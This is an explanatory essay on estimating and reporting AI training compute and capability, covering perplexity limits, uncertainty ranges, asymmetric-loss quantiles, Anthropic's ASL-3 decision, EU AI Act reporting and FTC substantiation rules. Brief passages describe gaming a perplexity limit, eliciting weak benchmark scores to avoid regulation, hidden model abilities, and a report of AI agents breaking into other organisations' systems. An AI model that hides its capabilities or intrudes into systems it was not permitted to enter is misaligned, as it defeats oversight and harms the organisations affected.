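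Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, pointed out that different companies' scores usually can't be compared directly, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Suppose two models both have a loss of 0.80 per token, but the first model's tokens average four bytes of text and the second's average five. The second model predicts 25 percent more text for the same loss, so it is the better predictor. Suleyman suggested that companies might report loss per byte instead, though they would still need a shared test set.

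Kaplan called the disclosure valuable and published Anthropic's own curve in return, but he objected to how the numbers were interpreted. He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning. According to IT之家, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's view that loss tends to indicate a minimum level of capability but not a maximum.

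OpenAI's own curve supports this objection. It shows little change in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and was much more capable. Pachocki's account of the mathematics results is also weaker evidence than the figures themselves, because the model with a loss of 0.76 may have had better reinforcement learning as well as better pretraining, and the post does not separate their effects.

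OpenAI's loss figures and its interpretation of them therefore need different kinds of support. The company holds the records behind the figures, so it is reasonable to expect accuracy and, ideally, an outside check. It has no such advantage in arguing that falling loss brings new abilities. Other researchers can test that idea against their own models, as Kaplan did, and OpenAI should have to argue for it like anyone else. Pachocki made the argument easier to assess by listing its weaknesses, one of which Kaplan's main objection develops in more detail.

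Outside checks would become more necessary if developers adopted a perplexity limit. A company now looks better if it reports a low loss, but under a limit it could gain by making its loss look high. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

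Auditors would easily notice that trick. To catch subtler ones, they would need to read the developer's training methods and data, and perhaps train the model further to uncover hidden abilities. Larsen and colleagues also expect honest disagreements about what counts as cheating, for example when a company changes how it divides text into tokens. They still support a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party settles disputes, and hope companies would improve the standard over time. Kaplan prefers a combination of measures, including capability tests after reinforcement learning and auditors working inside the companies.

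A developer that waited for a perfect measure would have published nothing. Cotra and Denain used OpenAI's figures to analyse the recent acceleration in pretraining, and Microsoft and Anthropic published their own figures within two weeks.

### Practices both sides could accept

People who want to withhold rough estimates mostly worry that readers will take them as fact, while those who want to publish them need the numbers to be available for use and criticism. A few habits would largely satisfy both groups.

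**The headline should include the range.** Together, the two 90% intervals for GPT-5.5 run from about 0.3 to 29 trillion parameters. A headline with that range would have attracted less attention than "9.7 trillion", and less attention was warranted because the evidence could not show whether GPT-5.5 was larger than the biggest open-weight model. An author who also needs a single figure can choose the middle of the range or a more cautious value, depending on which error would do more harm.

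A published estimate should state its inputs, so that anyone who disagrees with one can change it and recalculate instead of starting again. In the thread started by backslashN, for example, Nesov could say which assumptions he doubted when he reconsidered his estimate for Anthropic's Opus 4 models. He had assumed 8-bit training, 120 training tokens per active parameter, and chips running at 60 to 70 percent of their potential when serving users. His new guesses were 16-bit training, 60 tokens per parameter and about 40 percent.

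An author should vary each debatable setting, including several at once, and report the highest and lowest results. Li's table is a good model, though it would have been more useful in the original paper. If the answer changes fivefold, the published range should be at least that wide. Such tests cover only the choices that occur to the author. They would not have revealed the ambiguous questions, which Sturgeon and Chan found by inspecting the data.

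A published estimate should carry a confidence label with a defined meaning. Epoch AI's labels, each tied to a stated margin of error, help readers who will not study the calculation. A label should reflect the quality of the evidence as well as the calculated interval, because an interval can be narrow only because the author left out the largest source of uncertainty.

A correction should appear wherever readers will find the original number, and give the old value, the new one and the reason for changing it. Li replied beneath Sturgeon and Chan's critique and then revised the paper. Nesov posted his new estimate beside the old one within a day of McCandlish's statement, and explained that he was assuming some of the Opus 4 models were among those below 10²⁶ FLOP. If Anthropic later says otherwise, readers will know which part of his estimate to change.

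## How unequal costs of error affect the choice of figure

Some readers need a single number even when they have a well-founded range. A regulator has to place a model on one side of a threshold, and whoever plans the regulator's budget has to decide how many models its staff should be ready to inspect. The middle of the range is a sensible choice if errors in both directions do equal harm. If an error in one direction does more harm than an error of the same size in the other, which is called asymmetric loss, a better figure lies to one side of the middle. How far depends on the ratio of the harms and on how uncertain the estimate is.

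### From costs to a quantile

A loss function assigns a loss to every possible error. In the simplest unequal case, the loss is *a* for each unit the published figure is below the true value and *b* for each unit it is above. Let *x* be the published figure and F(x) the probability, in the publisher's judgement, that the true value is at or below *x*.

Suppose the publisher raises *x* by one small unit. If the true value is higher than *x*, the change saves *a*. If the true value is lower, the change costs *b*. Raising the figure is worthwhile as long as the expected saving, a(1 − F(x)), is greater than the expected cost, bF(x). The best figure is the one at which the two are equal:

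a(1 − F(x)) = bF(x), so F(x) = a/(a + b)

The best single figure is the a/(a + b) quantile of the publisher's beliefs, where a is the cost per unit of underestimating and b is the cost per unit of overestimating. The publisher believes the truth has probability a/(a + b) of lying below that figure. If the two costs are equal, the best figure is the median. If underestimating costs nine times as much as overestimating, it is the 90th percentile.

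*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) cites a 1961 textbook for this result and shows that the same figure is still best if costs depend on the ratio between the figure and the truth instead of the difference. That suits compute estimates, which people usually describe as wrong by some factor. The mean is the best figure when costs grow with the square of the error, but a different figure is best if the error is measured on a logarithmic scale.

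Electricity companies use the quantile rule to decide how much reserve power to hold. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) describes the choice as buying protection. If a unit of protection costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent, the buyer should cover everything up to the 90th percentile.

An AI regulator faces a similar choice about staffing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. Kumar and Manning warn that governments that underestimate the number may build too little capacity to enforce their rules. If leaving one model uninspected is nine times as bad as having idle capacity for one model, the regulator should plan for roughly 270 models instead of 165. The forecast includes some models that European law would not cover, so 270 is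 only an illustration.

### A worked example

Suppose an estimator's median for a model's training compute is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the 90% interval extends by a factor of 3 in each direction, from 1.7 × 10²⁵ to 1.5 × 10²⁶. The model is imaginary, though the median matches the one Epoch AI reportedly gives for GPT-5. Suppose also that the belief is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the compute follows a bell curve. On a bell curve, 90 percent of the probability lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle, so one standard deviation is ln 3/1.645, or about 0.668. Any quantile is then

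5 × 10²⁵ × e^(0.668z)

where *z* is the number of standard deviations from the middle, for example 1.28 for the 90th percentile.

| Cost of underestimating : overestimating | Quantile | Best figure (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 : 1 | 90th percentile | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 3 : 1 | 75th percentile | 7.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 1 : 1 | Median | 5.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 1 : 3 | 25th percentile | 3.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 1 : 9 | 10th percentile | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

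The mean is about 6.2 × 10²⁵, higher than the median because the true value could be much further above 5 × 10²⁵ than below it. Someone who publishes the mean therefore acts as if underestimating were about 1.7 times as bad as overestimating, perhaps without intending to.

There is about a 15 percent chance that training the model took more than 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in the revoked US executive order. Two people who agree on that chance, and on everything else about the model, can still publish figures on opposite sides of the threshold without either having made a calculation error.

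Under a legal threshold, the cost of an error does not really grow with its size. Mistaking 2 × 10²⁵ for 3 × 10²⁵ has no legal effect, while an error that crosses the threshold may have a large one. Suppose instead that wrongly treating the model as below the threshold has a fixed cost *A*, and wrongly treating it as above has a fixed cost *B*. The regulator should treat the model as above if the probability that it is above exceeds B/(A + B). If that probability is 15 percent, the regulator should treat the model as above when *A* is more than about 5.7 times *B*. The best single figure in the table also crosses 10²⁶ at a ratio of 5.7, so the two ways of describing the costs lead to the same decision.

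A regulator therefore doesn't need to know the exact ratio, only whether a missed model is more or less than about six times as bad as a false alarm. For the European threshold of 10²⁵, even that judgement is hardly necessary, because there is a 99 percent chance that the model is above it. A regulator would have to consider a false alarm more than 120 times as bad as a missed model before treating the model as below the threshold.

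Better evidence also makes the cost ratio matter less:

| 90% interval | Figure at 1 : 9 | Figure at 9 : 1 | Chance of exceeding 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a factor of 1.1 | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 5.4 × 10²⁵ | Practically zero |
| Within a factor of 3 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 15% |
| Within a factor of 10 | 8.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 31% |

A developer that can count the operations in its own logs has almost no uncertainty about the total. If it knows that it used 5 × 10²⁵ operations and publishes 2 × 10²⁵, it cannot defend the lower number as a cautious choice of quantile.

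### Who should choose the costs?

The formula combines a belief about the model with a judgement about harm. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether the person who supplies the belief must also supply the judgement. They use the term "inductive risk" for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, together with any harm that follows. In the example, the hypothesis is that training the model took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its probability is 85 percent.

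*The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) argues that scientists cannot avoid value judgements. Scientists have to accept or reject hypotheses as part of their job. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they must decide when it is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would demand more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

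Rudner's argument is persuasive when applied to the compute example. A probability of 85 percent may be enough for a journalist who wants to describe the model as smaller than its rivals. It is probably too low for an official who would use it to exempt the model from safety testing. Anyone who announces that the model is "below 10²⁶" without giving the probability has decided that 85 percent is enough, whether or not they thought about the consequences.

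Jeffrey (1956) argued in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that scientists should report probabilities instead of announcing verdicts, and leave the decisions to the people who face them. If a batch of polio vaccine might contain live virus, a doctor deciding whether to vaccinate a child needs more confidence in it than a vet deciding whether to vaccinate a pet monkey. If a scientist declares the batch safe or unsafe, the verdict will be wrong for one of them. Always applying the strictest standard would be wrong for everyone with less at stake.

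In the worked example, suppose the estimator publishes only the cautious figure of 1.2 × 10²⁶, and readers act on it as given. Compared with using the median, this roughly halves the expected loss for a reader who considers underestimating nine times as bad as overestimating. It roughly doubles the loss for a reader who considers the two errors equally bad, and makes it about five times as high for one who considers overestimating nine times as bad. If the estimator instead publishes the median and the interval, each reader can work out the figure that suits them.

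Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that reporting a probability of 85 percent means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 85 percent, so the scientist still has to decide whether the evidence for that hypothesis is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he counted the objection among the most serious difficulties for his view. He also conceded that actual scientific practice differs from his account, since physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability.

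*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) applies the argument to earlier stages of research, because scientists also risk error when they choose a method, classify data and interpret results. In studies of whether the pollutant dioxin causes cancer in laboratory animals, a stricter test of statistical significance produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects. Researchers can reduce one error without increasing the other only by improving the experiment, for instance by using more animals. Readers of the final result may never learn that the researchers made this trade-off.

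In the compute example, suppose the estimator could defend either a factor of 3 or a factor of 10 for the interval. The chance of exceeding 10²⁶ is 15 percent with the narrower interval and 31 percent with the wider one. A regulator who considers a missed model four times as bad as a false alarm should act once the chance reaches 20 percent. The estimator's choice of interval would therefore determine whether the regulator acts, even though the estimator reported only a probability, as Jeffrey recommended.

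Douglas thinks that values should affect only how much risk of each error to accept, and cannot stand in for evidence. Wanting a model to fall under regulation is no reason to believe that it was trained with more compute. Scientists should consider the foreseeable consequences of being wrong because they have authority, and because decision-makers often cannot see the choices behind a result.

*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) replies that scientists can avoid these choices by hedging their claims. They can report a range, repeat the analysis under several assumptions, or make the conclusion conditional on an assumption that they do not endorse. The estimator in the example could write, "The chance is 15 percent if the interval is a factor of 3, and 31 percent if it is a factor of 10. We cannot tell which interval is right." The arithmetic is certain, and the regulator now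 knows that the decision depends on the interval.

Betz quotes Douglas's 2009 reply to this kind of proposal, which is that a statement of uncertainty can itself be wrong, and deciding that it is accurate enough is another moral judgement. Betz answers that a claim can always be weakened until it is as secure as the facts people rely on everyday, such as that coal burns. His model is the UN climate panel's guidance for writing its reports, which distinguishes six levels of knowledge. At the lowest level, writers say only that a process is poorly understood, and at the highest they give a full probability distribution.

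Weakening a claim makes it safer but less useful. "The model may have taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP" would be true of almost any large model whose developer discloses nothing. An estimator also has to choose which assumptions to vary, since nobody can vary them all, as Li's estimates for GPT-5.5 showed.

Advisers often have to fit their findings into a prescribed form. Epoch AI's confidence labels allow only three interval widths, so an estimator who believes a factor of 5 is right has to overstate or understate the uncertainty. Steele concludes in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that science advisers have to make value judgements for deep-seated practical reasons, even though critics were right to find fault with Rudner's original argument.

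For published compute estimates, Jeffrey and Betz have the stronger argument about the final figure, since an estimator is free to hedge it. Douglas is right about the many smaller choices behind the estimate, which hedging can reduce but not eliminate. *To Hedge or Not to Hedge* adds that hedging is appropriate when the unhedged claim would depend on standards that people do not widely share. That applies here, because developers, investors and safety researchers disagree about how bad a missed danger is compared with a false alarm.

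### Treating a model as dangerous

Developers apply the same reasoning when they decide how strongly to protect a model. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which make it harder for users to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and for criminals to steal the model's parameters. Anthropic had released all its earlier models under the weaker ASL-2.

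According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the company had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the stronger ASL-3 safeguards. Its policy requires them unless Anthropic has established that a model is far enough below a certain level of dangerous capability, which puts the burden of proof on the claim that the model is safe. Anthropic had concluded that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3. Opus 4 did clearly better on the relevant tests, and Anthropic wrote in its full report that it "could not rule out the need" for the stronger standard.

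The threshold calculation from the compute example shows why this can be reasonable. If missing a danger would be 99 times as harmful as adding unnecessary safeguards, a developer should add the safeguards whenever the estimated chance of danger is above 1 percent. Getting that estimate below 1 percent may take far more testing than a developer can do before release. By the rule of three, even 100 failed attempts leave a success rate of 3 percent possible. These numbers are illustrative, as Anthropic did not publish a probability or a ratio of harms.

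Adopting the safeguards early also let Anthropic test and improve them before it needed them, whether or not Opus 4 was dangerous. The company said it would keep evaluating the model and might remove or adjust the safeguards if the model turned out to be below the threshold.

Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity, both in November 2026, involved similar reasoning. Dario Amodei presented the delay as a safety measure, but a delay alone is not evidence that anyone found a dangerous capability. OpenAI's proposal went further because it concerned models that did not exist yet. Jakub Pachocki's case for caution rests on not knowing what such models could do, so the proposed limit is not evidence that they would be dangerous.

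### "Treated as dangerous" and "shown to be dangerous"

A developer's tests can show that a model has a dangerous capability, show that it lacks the capability, or leave the question open. But the developer can only add safeguards or not, so a reader cannot infer the test result from that decision. If a developer adds safeguards whenever it puts the chance of danger above 1 percent, a reader who sees safeguards can conclude only that the developer's estimate was above 1 percent.

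Suppose a developer applies safeguards to ten models, each with a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. On average, one of them will be dangerous. A headline about "ten dangerous models" would overstate the expected number tenfold, even though the developer was right to safeguard all ten.

News coverage of Opus 4 both overstated and understated what Anthropic had found. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* described the model as "reaching ASL-3", which sounds like a test result, though the next sentence explained that Anthropic had not settled the question. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* said the model "hasn't technically passed" the threshold, which suggests Anthropic had found it to be below. A commenter on the EA Forum's copy of the Obsolete article was unsure how Anthropic distinguished a model that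 had reached ASL-3 from one it treated as if it had. Part of the confusion comes from the name, because "ASL-3" refers to a set of safeguards but sounds like a property of the model.

People who mistakenly think that Anthropic showed Opus 4 to be dangerous will overestimate what AI could do in 2025. If Anthropic had removed the safeguards after further tests, as it said it might, they could have seen this as abandoning a commitment. Developers may also hesitate to take precautions if journalists and courts treat every precaution as an admission that a model is dangerous. The opposite mistake is at least as risky, because people who think Anthropic found the model safe may ask for the safeguards to be removed.

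### Costs in both directions

A cautious policy can err too, and different people pay for the two kinds of error.

| Error | Cost | Who mostly pays |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | Nobody notices a dangerous capability | The public |
| Too low | A model escapes regulation | The public, and competitors that follow the rules |
| Too low | Regulators hire too few staff | The public, and developers waiting for decisions |
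| Too high | Safeguards block legitimate work | Users |
| Too high | Rivals race to match an advance that did not happen | Rivals at first, then everyone if they cut corners on safety |
| Too high | Developers or governments pay for needless protection | Shareholders, customers and taxpayers |
| Too high | People stop believing warnings | The public, when a later warning is correct |

Some of these effects have already appeared. Anthropic acknowledges that its ASL-3 safeguards sometimes affect legitimate requests and need some extra computing power, and its security programme involves more than 100 controls. The false rumours in November 2026 that AI had broken widely used encryption alarmed cryptocurrency owners for days. Racing is harder to document, but a developer that believes its rival used 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP may order more chips than it would if it believed the figure was 5 × 10²⁵.

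Errors in either direction can reduce trust, since understatement can also damage researchers' credibility, as Bowman argued. Always choosing the higher figure is therefore not necessarily safe. If repeated false alarms lead people to ignore a correct warning, that harm should count against overestimating, and it may bring the best figure closer to the median.

The simple loss function is also limited because it assumes that harm is proportional to the size of the error. A missed weapons capability could cause a catastrophe, while a slightly wrong compute figure might cause no harm. When harm can rise this sharply, a developer should compare the actual options, such as releasing the model with or without stronger safeguards, rather than adjust a number and hope it leads to the right decision.

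### When the publisher benefits from one direction

A developer near a legal threshold bears the cost of an estimate that is too high, because it has to comply with rules that may not apply, while the public bears most of the risk of an estimate that is too low. A developer that considered only its own interests might therefore treat an overestimate as nine times as bad as an underestimate and publish 2.1 × 10²⁵. A regulator that considered the public's interests might use the reverse weighting and arrive at 1.2 × 10²⁶. The developer could truthfully say that it had applied a standard statistical rule to an honest belief, but its figure would be biased because it left out the risk to the public.

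A company can also have an incentive to choose a high capability figure, because it may impress investors. Describing a model as dangerous can likewise advertise its power. Outside groups have incentives too, since a safety group may attract more attention with an alarming number and a sceptic with a low one. Anthropic's ASL-3 decision is somewhat more credible than a statement of concern alone, because the company accepted real burdens. Its willingness to accept them is evidence that it took the risk seriously, but not that the risk was real.

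The decision should take into account the costs to everyone it affects, including people who have no part in making it. For a public rule, this is a reason to let an accountable institution set the ratio. Betz similarly argues, about science in general, that in a democracy legitimate institutions should decide collective goals, not a handful of experts. A regulator could, for example, require developers to report any model with more than a 10 percent chance of exceeding the threshold. Developers would then supply the probability, and their own preferences about the costs would not affect the result unless they skewed that estimate.

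For most published estimates, no regulator chooses which figure to use, so the publisher can give the median and the interval, and add a cautious figure only for a particular decision. Anyone who would gain from the cautious figure should also show what it would be if the opposite error were the more harmful one. Under some legal tests, how much evidence a company needs already depends partly on the consequences of a false claim.

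### Labelling a cautious figure

A cautious figure without a label misleads, even if the publisher calculated it correctly, because most readers will take a lone number as the publisher's best guess. Gneiting quotes economists who described a similar problem in forecasting, where users sometimes assume that forecasters report the mean, although some may report medians or other quantiles.

A well-informed forecaster can score worse than an ignorant one if the figure they report doesn't match the scoring rule. In Gneiting's simulation, forecasters predicted the price of a volatile asset 100,000 times. One knew exactly how the prices arose and always reported the mean. Another ignored all evidence and always predicted 0.05. The ignorant forecaster had the lower average absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97, because the median, not the mean, minimizes expected absolute error. A forecaster who had the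 same knowledge as the first, but knew the scoring rule in advance and reported the median, scored 0.86. An estimator who publishes 90th percentiles without labeling them will look equally incompetent, since the true value should turn out lower nine times out of ten.

Caution also accumulates when people don't label it. Suppose a regulator sees the figure of 1.2 × 10²⁶, takes it for a median with a factor-of-3 interval, and moves to the 90th percentile again, reaching about 2.8 × 10²⁶. Under the estimator's original belief, there is only a 0.5 percent chance that the model exceeds that figure. Each person meant to apply a ratio of 9 to 1, but together they have applied a ratio of about 190 to 1. If more analysts and officials do the same, readers will learn very little about the model from the final number.

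Cautious figures also distort comparisons between models. If one group publishes high figures because it worries about missed dangers, and another publishes low ones because it worries about false alarms, two identical models can appear to differ by a factor of 5.5. A plot of such figures over time may show a trend that comes entirely from which group published each figure. A database should therefore store best guesses and intervals, and keep cautious figures in a separate field.

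A label can be short. For the worked example, it could read: "Our median estimate is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP (90% interval 1.7 × 10²⁵ to 1.5 × 10²⁶). To decide whether to request the developer's records, we use the 90th percentile, 1.2 × 10²⁶, because we consider missing a model nine times as bad as making an unnecessary request." A reader who weighs the two errors differently can choose another quantile without redoing the estimate.

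The label for a capability classification should separate the finding from the action and state what evidence would change the decision. Anthropic did most of this in its announcement. It called the question undetermined and said it might remove the safeguards later, but did not specify which results would lead it to do so. A short, accurate headline was also possible: "Anthropic adds weapons safeguards to Claude Opus 4 after failing to rule out the need for them."

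## What the law requires of published claims

The law can require a developer to report a figure to an authority and, separately, restrict what the developer tells the public. If a developer reports a model's training compute to the European Commission, the Commission must protect trade secrets, so the public may never see the number. US advertising law does not force a company to publish anything, but a company that advertises an accuracy figure must already have evidence for it.

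| Claim | Duty to tell an authority | Duty about the public statement |
|---|---|---|
| A model sold in the EU took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train | Yes, the European Commission | None under the AI Act |
| An AI product is 98 percent accurate (US advertisement) | Only if an authority demands the evidence | The company needs evidence beforehand |
| A company's AI works as described (US share prospectus) | The company files the prospectus with the securities regulator | No material falsehoods |
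| A frontier model poses little catastrophic risk (California) | Summaries of some risk assessments | No material falsehoods, with a good-faith exception |
| An outsider's estimate of a model's training compute | None | None of the above |
| An academic finding that AI cannot do a task | None | None of the above |

Epoch AI does not sell the models whose compute it estimates, and an academic who writes that AI cannot do a task is not advertising a product. Li was legally free to publish 9.7 trillion as GPT-5.5's parameter count after four days of work. Fraud laws still apply to these authors, but they do not cover honest mistakes. McCandlish's statement about Claude's training compute is a borderline case. It did not advertise a product, but Anthropic's shares are now publicly traded, so a false statement that mattered to investors could break securities law.

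### Reporting compute to the European Commission

Under the AI Act, a model has "high-impact capabilities" if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has these capabilities, and classifies it as posing systemic risk. Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. In July 2025, the European Commission issued guidelines on how to apply the threshold. The Commission bases its enforcement on them, but they do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

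A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies allocate compute before pretraining starts, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total by then. A developer that plans a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP cannot wait until the run is over. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer must monitor its compute use throughout the model's life, because later training could push the total over. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures and describes the method, including any approximations.

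Developers may estimate training compute by multiplying chip time by chip speed, counting the operations that the model's design requires, or using any other method. The guidelines have separate rules on which operations to include. The result must, in the developer's best judgement, be accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. The Commission also expects developers to record their method, assumptions and uncertainties. Developers must keep each model's technical documentation up to date and provide it on request to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body.

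Because of the margin, a model with an estimate between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP could be on either side of the threshold. For example, a developer that estimates 8.0 × 10²⁴ may have used up to 1.04 × 10²⁵. The duty to notify depends on the estimate itself, so a developer whose estimate is in this range but below the threshold only has to keep monitoring. In effect, the guidelines treat overestimates and underestimates as equally bad.

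Outsiders often cannot achieve 30 percent. For an estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP, the margin runs from 7 × 10²⁴ to 1.3 × 10²⁵, while Epoch AI's best label, Confident, allows anything from 3.3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵. Some outside estimates are much better than their labels, as a few models with well-documented compute show:

| Model and method | Estimate (FLOP) | Documented figure (FLOP) | Error, as a share of the estimate |
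|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, simple operation count | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.06 × 10²⁵ | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, chip time at 40% utilisation | 4.4 × 10²⁵ | 4.06 × 10²⁵ | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V3, chip time at 40% utilisation | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, test scores | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 4.06 × 10²⁵ | 56% |
| Llama 3 70B, test scores | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 69% |

Outsiders can meet the European standard if they know a model's size and dataset, but usually not if they have only test scores. The DeepSeek-V3 error comes entirely from guessing utilisation, which a developer can measure. A 30 percent margin is therefore reasonable for developers, but it would keep most outside estimators from publishing if it applied to them.

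Uncertainty also affects how many companies the rules appear to cover. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above that level and another 126 that might be above it.

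A developer can contest the presumption that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. The developer has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. Safeguards do not count in its favour, because a model with safeguards still poses risks that someone has to manage. The developer can use actual or forecast benchmark results to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced models.

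This gives the developer a reason to want low scores, which it could get by making little effort to elicit the model's best performance. The Commission has some protection against this. It strongly advises developers to include details such as the model's size and training methods, and it can reverse its decision if the information turns out to be misleading.

The level of capability that counts as high-impact rises as the most advanced models improve, but the compute threshold stays at 10²⁵ until the Commission changes it. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. In April, however, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although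 experts and EU governments had urged one.

### European enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models itself, and require a developer to reduce risks or withdraw a model. The Commission can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Amendments in July postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, but the power to fine model developers still took effect in August, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

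The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, gives the date as 24 August, while the legal news site Mondaq gives 29 August. One set of requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the Office. Mätzler writes that the Office now expects these companies to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk, which include the compute threshold.

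The EU AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after the companies' AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Both companies had already disclosed documents voluntarily, but the Office considered them insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers the incidents.

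According to Mondaq, a developer that ignores a request, or gives an inaccurate, incomplete or misleading answer, faces the same maximum fine of €15 million or 3 percent of turnover. A false compute figure sent to the AI Office could therefore lead to a fine. Publishing that figure in a press release would not break this rule, although EU consumer law prohibits misleading advertising.

### The American rule on advertising

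In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Under its policy statement on substantiation (FTC, 1984), a company must have evidence that provides a "reasonable basis" for every objective claim about a product before advertising it. If the company refers to a particular kind of evidence in an advertisement, such as by saying "tests prove", it must have at least the evidence it claims to have.

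For other claims, the amount of evidence depends on what are known as the Pfizer factors, after a 1972 FTC decision about the drug company:

- the type of claim;
- the type of product;
- the consequences if the claim is false;
- the benefits if the claim is true;
- the cost of developing evidence for it;
- the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable.

The strength of evidence a company needs depends partly on the consequences of a false claim. A company that advertises an AI model for diagnosing cancer needs stronger evidence than one that advertises a model for recommending films. The cost of obtaining evidence can reduce how much is required, and a clinical trial costs far more than a benchmark run. The FTC gives no formula for weighing these factors, so a company cannot calculate in advance exactly how much evidence is enough.

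A company can break the rule by making a true claim without a reasonable basis for it. The FTC warned in its Pfizer decision that an unsupported claim was unlawful "[w]hether or not the claim [was] true", as the law review note *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test* quotes it. Suppose a developer guesses that its model answers 90 percent of tax questions correctly, advertises the figure, and only then runs a test that confirms it. The developer has still broken the law, because it had no reasonable basis when it advertised the figure.

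The FTC may consider evidence gathered after a claim is made when deciding whether a case is worth bringing, whether the earlier evidence was adequate, and how strict an order to impose. If the later evidence proves the claim true, the FTC says a formal complaint is often inappropriate. But a company cannot use entirely new evidence to replace evidence it lacked when it made the claim.

The rule also covers any claim that customers reasonably take an advertisement to imply. If a company advertises the score of an experimental model, and customers reasonably assume that the version on sale performs as well, the company needs evidence that it does. Meta disclosed that its Llama 4 score on LMArena came from an experimental version, but a disclosure that readers overlook may not change what they take the advertisement to mean.

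### The Workado case

Workado, a US company, advertised that its tool for detecting AI-written text was more than 98 percent accurate across all types of text from AI programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025) describes the agency's complaint that Workado lacked evidence for this figure. According to the complaint, the model behind the tool was trained to classify only academic writing, but customers mostly submitted marketing text. The tool was right about 53 percent of the time on non-academic text written by AI.

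An accuracy of 53 percent is only slightly better than a coin toss and far below the 98 percent Workado claimed. The 98 percent figure might have been defensible if Workado had limited it to academic text. The central problem was that the claim covered more than the test did, which is also why GPQA scores are weak evidence of general reasoning ability.

Workado settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The FTC approved the final order on 28 August 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. Workado may no longer advertise how well its detectors work without reliable evidence that is good, extensive and recent enough to support the claim. It must also keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement, and describe the evidence for any new claim on its website within a day of making it. The order has nine provisions, none of which requires a payment,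 and lasts 20 years with some exceptions.

The duty to describe evidence publicly goes further than the general rule, which lets a company keep its evidence private until the FTC asks for it. The case does not settle how much evidence a developer needs for a broader claim, such as a claim that a model can do legal research. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) concluded that the standards for AI performance claims were still developing, but would probably require information about how a company trained and tested its model.

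### The FTC's inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI

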